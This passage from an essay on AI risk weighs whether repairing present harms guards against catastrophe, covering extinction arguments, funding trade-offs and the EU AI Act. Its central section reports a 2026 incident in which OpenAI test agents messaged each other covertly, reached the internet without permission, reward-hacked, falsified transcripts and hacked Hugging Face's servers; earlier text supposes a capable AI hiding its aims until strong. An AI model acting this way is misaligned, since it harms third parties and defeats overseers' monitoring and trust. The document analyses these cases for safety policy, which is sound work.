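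One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but the world recovered, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent. Her scenario also requires several kinds of harm to keep getting worse for years while governments fail to control any of them. That could happen, but she doesn't estimate how likely it is.

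### No second attempt

Repairing small harms does much less to prepare us for a sudden catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues cite several philosophers who think humanity would probably have only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence.

Small failures could precede even a catastrophe that allows no second attempt, but a capable system might avoid them. If it expects people to correct it after a minor theft, it may do better to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed. The small failures would then all come from systems that can't plan this far ahead, and repairing those systems would not fix the one that can. Engineers might even take the falling number of accidents as a sign that their methods were working.

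But there would be no warning at all only if the system, and every weaker system before it, hid its aims well from the beginning. A system that hides its aims badly produces the kind of small failure that people can investigate. So the objection is strongest if abilities improve in large jumps, because the stage when systems hide their aims badly might then be very short or not happen at all.

### Evidence that may be unsafe to gather

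A parachutist whose parachute fails gets no second attempt either, but the manufacturer can test the design on dummies first, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a superintelligence. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme. They name it after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. Testing it directly would risk extinction, and even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which is dangerous if the hypothesis is right.

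That leaves theory, and they use the example of a rocket to explain why it is difficult. Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle their disagreement, however precise it is. Likewise, a model for testing the argument about extinction must include whatever the argument relies on. It can't reduce human values to simple labels. It must let the machine take apart almost anything for resources and find some way around the limits its designers set, and it must allow for human extinction. For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to work out the machine's best strategy.

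| Model | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|
| A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" | It reduces human values to labels |
| A program that classifies photographs | It can't take anything apart |
| A boat-racing game | A boat can crash, but humanity can't die out |
| A perfect simulation of a distant part of the universe | There are no people in it |
| The real world | It is too complicated for experts to solve |

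Each requirement makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be impossible to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI could be a real danger that existing scientific methods cannot detect.

Kovarik and colleagues also mention two reasons for hope. The hypothesis concerns machines with unlimited power to pursue a goal, and such machines may be impossible. Researchers may also be able to study parts of the question separately, such as whether restrictions on a machine hold. They imagine a powerful robot whose makers have told it to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade a person to act for it, build a helper that the order doesn't cover, or rub out the chalk. Researchers can look for similar behaviour in systems far too weak to threaten humanity, but they will learn less about stronger systems, because a restriction that works on a weak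 system may fail on its successor.

### The climber and the chalk

Repairs could also do harm by succeeding. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones than to help her reach a height from which a fall would kill her. The version for AI has four premises:

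1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

The argument concludes that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so repairing smaller problems counts as one of these measures if it postpones a failure of that size.

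The argument is aimed at systems that keep becoming more powerful as long as nothing goes badly wrong. Its proponents don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists to maintain aircraft, because these precautions don't obviously make scalpels or aircraft more dangerous over time. A fence around a factory robot should be exempt for the same reason.

A simple model makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that AI's power doubles every year and that a failure does damage in proportion to that power, starting at 1 unit in the first year. If the chance of failure is the same every year, at some value q above one half, the expected damage of the first failure is:

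q ÷ (2q − 1)

The last two rows of the table cover cases in which safety improves each year.

| Yearly chance of failure | Expected damage of the first failure |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.5 units |
| 60% | 3 units |
| 50% | Infinite |
| 50% at first, then halving every year | Infinite |
| 50% at first, then falling by three quarters every year | About 0.7 units |

Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 75% to 60% doubles the expected damage, because the failure tends to come later and do more harm. At 50%, the expected damage is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble, with damage in place of prizes. Halving the chance every year still leaves it infinite because power doubles in the same time, so in this model safety has to improve faster than power grows. A limit on the damage, such as the death of everyone alive, would make the expected damage finite in every row, but Cappelen and colleagues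 aren't sure there is a limit, because a machine might do worse than kill everyone.

Optimists reject the argument's first premise and say that safety can improve fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people somewhere, and that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas a machine can do damage without being precise. Even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, a brief period in which danger exceeds safety could still be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make a failure that kills 10,000 people certain. Companies could also stop making their systems more powerful, a possibility that Cappelen and colleagues leave for future work. If they did, postponing a failure would no longer make it worse.

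Another response is to reject the second premise by arguing that the climber's landing can be softened. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for the worst disasters, since nobody can undo a death. But they allow that fixing handles to the cliff might be a great idea, because the climber could use them to climb and also grab one if she fell.

Supporters of the step-by-step approach are most likely to say that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This assumes that the climber learns nothing from earlier climbs. They add that people may learn too slowly to keep up. That is a better reply, but it supports waiting longer between climbs rather than withholding the climber's chalk. If early falls are less harmful than late ones, as they say, it makes sense to investigate the early falls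 thoroughly.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Hugging Face's announcement from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

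| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent that should be working alone leaves a message for other agents |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and some unauthorised internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and the staff on duty decide not to stop the evaluation |
| July 5–8 | OpenAI repairs the service that the agents had misused, and they find another way to communicate |
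| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to their connection with Hugging Face |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack, and the victim had stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

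OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and some of its tasks were impossible. They soon found a way to cheat but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

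According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and took no part in it.

OpenAI then isolated its test systems more strictly and began requiring automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken. The evidence clearly supports this change, because 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

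### Warnings and pauses

Supporters of the step-by-step approach can point out that a serious warning came before a disaster and that the company acted on it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. No leading laboratory paused in response to an open letter in 2023, but OpenAI paused in 2026 after an observed harm and in preparation for a more capable model. This makes the checkpoints argument look stronger, at least for a danger that has already caused an incident.

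It looks less convincing as an account of how an industry would behave. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones that anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Its pause doesn't bind the developers of those models. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests. If three companies have had the same kind of accident, the cause is probably broader than one badly designed test.

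OpenAI's first repair resembles the early repairs to the Therac-25. In early July the company rebuilt the service that the agents had misused, but it didn't yet understand why they were communicating, and by July 8 they were communicating again. It later found that training may have rewarded some of this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead and received a high reward. If training produces the behaviour, stronger security around the test will contain it without removing it. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

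METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, has therefore called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. That is a long time for a company that wants to resume training, and it is one reason developers may learn from one failure too late to prevent the next.

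Investigators also need records they can trust. The agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts to fool the scoring program, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. These falsifications were small and meant to deceive a program. Agents that wanted to deceive people could make detection and repair much less reliable.

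OpenAI offers some evidence that its new precautions would have worked. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the instructions and software used in its public products could make the model over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. These results are encouraging, but a failure is easier to catch after studying it, and OpenAI's investigators had improved their monitoring with this incident in mind.

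These warnings came from general-purpose agents. A regulator could have fixed every fault in driverless cars and factory robots without learning that hundreds of agents might organise an attack to improve their test scores. The lessons about people from earlier computer accidents apply much better here. In this case, staff dismissed an alarm, and one team's observations didn't reach the leaders who needed them. Anyone who had studied those earlier accidents could have recommended clearer rules about when to stop, and OpenAI has now introduced some.

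The incident also provides some observable evidence for part of the argument about extinction. It was an unplanned test of whether restrictions hold, and they didn't. The agents gathered passwords and access that would be useful for many purposes, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But they were pursuing a test score, and past rewards may have encouraged them to look for ways around obstacles. The incident therefore supports the view that training can produce some power-seeking, but it is much weaker evidence that such systems would go on to disempower humanity.

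Whether OpenAI's repairs help prevent larger harms depends on what the company does next. If better isolation gives it the confidence to run far more powerful agents, the next failure could be worse than this one. The thirty-minute rule limits the damage once something has gone wrong, but only if the alarm works. In July the agents were able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

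## How to divide attention and money

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack dealt with a harm that had happened and also helped people learn about more capable systems. Most spending can't serve both purposes as well. A government that hires another crash investigator can't spend the same salary on a researcher who studies how AI might escape control. People who work on present harms have long complained that fears about the future take attention and money away from their work.

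### Does one worry crowd out the other?

The best-known version of this complaint is Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial from June 2023. A few weeks earlier, scientists and company heads had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The editors objected that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought such talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

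In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. Price thinks AI should be at least as safe as commercial flying, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

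This is a good reason not to dismiss a risk, but it helps less in deciding how to divide a budget. The shuttle engineers wanted to delay one launch, whereas a great many imaginable disasters might have a probability above one in 10 million. Price accepts that money and time are limited. He wants people to study short-term and long-term risks together, partly to avoid wasteful specialisation.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the distraction argument into two claims. The first is that talk of extinction has effects such as more investment in AI and more influence for executives. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. They doubt both claims. ChatGPT's success explains the investment well enough, and executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing down risks. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one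 on catastrophic risks. He did sign a narrower law on catastrophic risks a year later.

They concede that the two concerns sometimes call for different work. For example, someone worried about bias might pay to clean up a model's training data, which someone worried about a takeover might think useless.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in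 style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact each would have. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed their ratings. The last column adjusts for testing many hypotheses, which produces some apparent effects by chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Clear effect? |
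|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| | Third | +0.31 on a 10-point scale | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | Just short |
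| | Third | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | No |
| | Third | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | No |

Only the drop of 0.42 fits the distraction argument, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

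The results are fairly strong evidence about opinions, at least among people who answer online surveys. But a participant can give both kinds of harm ten out of ten, whereas a ministry has to divide a limited budget, and a minister who worries about both may have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly cautions that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

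Budgets would be better evidence than surveys, but no reliable public count shows what governments, companies and charities spend on addressing each kind of harm. Many projects would also be hard to classify, since a team testing a model before its release may check both for racial bias and for whether the model could help someone make bioweapons. Spending on either kind of harm is almost certainly small compared with investment in AI itself. Swoboda and colleagues cite an estimate that funding for generative AI alone reached $25.2 billion in 2023.

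Campaigners have found that present harms are also the easier cause to promote. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in getting this right. If they are right, people who fear extinction may gain support by talking about ordinary harms, though a funder would still have to decide which work to pay for.

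### Three programmes with one budget

Suppose that a funder can afford only one of three programmes, which all cost the same. The figures are invented.

- Programme O (for "observed") repairs a fault in a specialised system and has a 90% chance of preventing 50 deaths.
- Programme A (for "AI safety") lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million, at a time when 8.2 billion people are alive.
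- Programme S (for "speculative") lowers the risk of human extinction by 10⁻¹⁵, and its supporters say that 10³⁰ future lives are at stake.

The expected number of lives is 45 for O, 8,200 for A and 10¹⁵ for S. The ranking depends on whose lives count and on whether the funder ignores very small chances.

| How the funder counts | O | A | S | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As each programme's supporters do | 45 | 8,200 | 10¹⁵ | S |
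| Living people only | 45 | 8,200 | 0.000008 | A |
| As in the first row, ignoring chances below one in a billion | 45 | 8,200 | 0 | A |
| The same 10³⁰ future lives for A and S | 45 | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁵ | A |

S wins only in the first row, where its supporters count future people and A's supporters don't. A protects those people too, just as a donation to AI safety did in Balfour's pub story. Once the funder counts them for both programmes, A is a billion times better than S. Counting consistently therefore lets the funder reject S without a probability threshold, but a funder who had to choose between S and O would still face the original problem.

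The choice between A and O is more realistic, and it depends on how far the funder trusts the figure of one in a million. If only living people count, the two programmes are equally good when A lowers the risk by:

45 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 5.5 in a billion

A would therefore still be as good as O if its supporters had overestimated its effect by a factor of 180. If the true reduction is two in a billion, A passes the threshold but saves only about 16 lives, so O is better. A funder who also counts 10³⁰ future lives would prefer A by an enormous margin at two in a billion, but would ignore it at one in two billion because that is below the threshold.

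A might also make things worse. Suppose it lowers the risk by one in a million with probability p, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved is:

8,200 × (2p − 1)

If p is 60%, A saves 1,640 lives in expectation. At 50% it saves none, and at 49% it loses 164. A beats O as long as p is above about 50.3%. Although that is barely above even odds, the funder still has to know whether the programme is more likely to help or harm.

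O may also be worth more than it seems. If investigating the fault taught engineers something that lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, that would save another 82 lives in expectation, nearly twice as many as the repair itself. The funder would then have to compare two uncertain effects on extinction, and O would lose some of the certainty that made it attractive.

### Kent's three checks

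The example gave a probability for every programme. For proposals whose probabilities are less clear, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, suggests three checks to make before being swayed by a large expected value. People should be confident of a lower limit on the probability, be confident of an upper limit on the impact, and look for other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is at least as large.

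Kent has long argued that small probabilities can matter. Around 2000, some physicists wondered whether a particle collider might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a reaction and destroy the Earth. One risk assessment put the chance at no more than 2 in 100,000. Kent pointed out that this limit still allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive, and very roughly 10¹³ if future people count. He says colleagues resisted even the basic point that a disaster's size matters as well as its probability.

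Kent's own proposal is a harder case. He suspects that physicists will find a theory underlying quantum mechanics, and that it might allow computers far more powerful than quantum computers. He also thinks people may have only about 30 years left to direct physics research before AI takes over. He would therefore like people to make any such discovery soon, while they can still shape how AI develops.

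On the first check, Kent puts the chance that new kinds of measurement will lead to much more powerful computing in the medium term at 1%. He gives another 1% to a separate route through laws of physics connected with consciousness. These are his considered opinions, a weaker basis than a lower limit. On a related question, he has bet one case of wine against a colleague's hundred that physics will go beyond standard quantum measurement theory by 2040. Anyone who puts the chance of that above about 1% should want Kent's side, so the bet is some evidence that his opinion is sincere, but it isn't evidence that the opinion is correct.

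For the proposal to work, extra funding must also bring the discovery forward by enough to matter, and the earlier discovery must make the future of AI better. Suppose each step has a 10% chance. Kent's 1% then becomes a one in 10,000 chance that the funding helps. He argues that even credences a thousand times smaller than his would justify supporting research, unless worries about Pascal's mugging require heavily discounting the impact. With a credence that small, the chance that the funding helps would be one in 10 million.

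The second check is more troublesome. Kent describes the impact as a "technological and AI revolution" but doesn't quantify it. A funder could set the limit at the 8.2 billion people now alive, but the revolution might also hurt them. More powerful computers could speed up the development of dangerous AI, and Kent says expert opinion on whether humans can steer it ranges "from hubris to despair". If humans can't, making the discovery late or never might be better.

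Kent's proposal already assumes that superhuman AI may arrive within decades. Its rivals include direct attempts to make that AI safe, which have the same stakes and don't need new physics, so most of them should come first. Kent says he has no definitive answers to these questions and asks for more people to work on them, which seems reasonable. Some of the experiments, such as testing whether gravity obeys quantum theory, would be worth doing for the physics alone. But the checks don't support moving a large part of an AI safety budget into his proposal.

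Programme S would fail the first check, because it is hard to imagine evidence that could establish a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ and rule out zero.

### What economists would spend

The economist Charles Jones's analysis in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) relies on neither tiny probabilities nor the welfare of future generations. If a life is valued at the usual $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

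In his model, people choose how much to consume now and how much to spend on lowering a risk that will arrive once, after T years. For small amounts, the best share of GDP to spend each year is roughly:

W − 1 ÷ (E × T)

W is the value of removing all the risk that money can remove, measured in years of GDP. E is the fraction of that risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction after ten years is 1%, and half of it is removable. The average American's remaining life will by then be worth about 120 years of consumption, after discounting, so W is 120 × 1% × 0.5, or 0.6. He guesses that E is 0.5, which makes the second term 0.2. The formula gives 40% of GDP, but it isn't accurate for shares this large. Solving the full model gives 15.8%.

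| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | Zero |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said this is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

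Jones's budget of zero for a 0.1% risk is surprising, because Greaves and MacAskill use the same risk, and their figures made a billion dollars of American government spending look like a bargain. The results differ because Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, whereas in Jones's main case the first billion removes only about 0.001% of it, roughly 900 times less. There is little evidence for either figure, so the right budget could be anything from nothing to a sixth of the economy.

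The average of 8.1% doesn't establish how much a government should spend either, because it averages the best answers to 10 million different situations, and a government that doesn't know which situation it is in needs a single policy for all of them. Jones's strongest result is the more modest one that people who care only about their own lives should want to spend a great deal more if the risk is around 1% and spending can reduce it by a reasonable amount.

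Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones. AI that can do all valuable work better than people arrives (p₁) and takes over the important decisions (p₂). Its goals may conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃). If they don't, they may go wrong later in a way that the system can't correct (p₄). That gives:

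Chance of catastrophe = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a probability of 50%, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner stress that such inputs are rough guesses. They care more about how valuable extreme wealth would be, because this determines how much risk is worth taking.

Suppose people consume 20 times the minimum they need to live, and AI would either multiply this by a million or kill everyone. One of the formulas Growiec and Prettner consider gives consumption C a value of 1 − 1/C. Life today is then worth 0.95 and even infinite wealth would be worth only 1, so people should refuse the gamble if the risk of extinction is above 5%. If value instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, it has no ceiling. Life today is then worth about 3.0 and the rich future 16.8, so people should accept a risk of up to 82%.

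Growiec and Prettner prefer formulas that put a ceiling on value, which fit most estimates of how people behave. They conclude that a planner acting for everyone would pay a lot to reduce the risk, and might decide not to build such AI at all if some risk remained. A ceiling can protect Pascal from the mugger, but here it makes people more cautious about AI, because it limits the value of the enormous wealth they are promised, while they risk losing the life they already have. They add that the politicians and executives who decide whether to build such AI may be much more willing to gamble than the people they decide for.

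### Fat tails

Climate economists had already argued about whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle catastrophe. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2008) showed that if people are unsure how a system works, the probability distribution of outcomes can have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes remain fairly probable even after learning from the evidence.

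If a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, losses of 1, 10, 100 and so on each add the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg gamble. If a loss ten times as large is a hundredth as likely, the contributions shrink from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01 and so on, and the total is about 1.1. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions under which society's expected loss is unlimited, whatever the most likely outcome is.

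William Nordhaus (2010) answered that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on how strongly people dislike risk. Capping the loss, for example at the death of everyone now alive, would also keep the expected loss finite. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details.

The theorem would be little use for dividing a budget even if its conditions held, because climate change, pandemics and AI might all have fat tails, and a funder can't rank three unlimited losses. Weitzman's basic idea still holds. When people don't understand a system well, a plan based on the most likely outcome will give too little weight to the worst ones, and research that rules some of them out can be very valuable.

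### Splitting the budget and paying for information

If O and A could each use any amount of money equally well, a funder who wanted to save the most lives in expectation should give everything to one of them. It makes sense to split the budget when each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Suppose that four times the money only doubles the number of lives a programme saves. The best share for O is then:

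45² ÷ (45² + a²)

Here a is the number of lives that A would save with the whole budget. O gets half the money if a is 45, a fifth if a is 90, 1% if a is 450, and 0.003% if a is the original 8,200. Diminishing returns therefore justify a substantial split only when the two estimates are fairly close.

Funders who split their budgets more evenly usually do so because they don't trust one scale to measure everything. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky went on to help run, called its version "worldview diversification". It set aside money for several views about what matters, rather than giving it all to the view with the largest numbers. In the example with constant returns, an even split saves about 4,100 lives in expectation instead of 8,200, but it gives a 90% chance of preventing 25 deaths that somebody can count. The even split sacrifices a lot if the estimate for A is good,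 but it is a sensible precaution if that estimate might be worthless.

Governments may also owe something to particular people. The Dutch state had to compensate the parents it had ruined, even if the same money could have saved more lives in expectation elsewhere.

Often the best use of the next dollar is to find out more. Suppose A is equally likely to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million or to raise it by the same amount. It then saves nobody in expectation, so the funder should choose O and its 45 lives. Now suppose that a study could tell whether A helps, and that it gives the right answer 60% of the time. If the result is favourable, A is worth 1,640 lives in expectation and the funder should switch to it. If the result is unfavourable, the funder stays with O. Each result has an even chance, so:

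(50% × 1,640) + (50% × 45) ≈ 840 lives

Even this unreliable study raises the expected number of lives from 45 to about 840, before subtracting its cost. A perfect one would raise it to about 4,100. But a study is useless if no possible result would change the decision, or if the result comes too late. If the research takes ten years and the danger arrives in five, it might be better to act on a guess.

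A funder doesn't always have to choose between the repair and the study. O works whatever the study finds, so a funder with a slightly larger budget could pay for both the repair and research into A now, then decide whether A deserves serious money. This split doesn't require anyone to settle in advance how much a future life is worth.

### One law for both

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets rules for others that it classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties, and the makers of the most powerful ones must also test for "systemic" risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice for these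 companies lists loss of human control among the risks to examine.

The parts apply at different times. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses and added a new ban.

| Part of the law | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on uses such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
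| Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| Duties for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and toys | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) |

With the new ban, lawmakers revised the rules after people had been harmed. The postponement looks more like what Nature's editors feared, since the duties for the largest models already apply while those for a program like the Dutch one are still more than a year away. But fear of extinction doesn't seem to have caused the delay. The technical standards that companies need to comply weren't ready, and businesses had complained about the cost.
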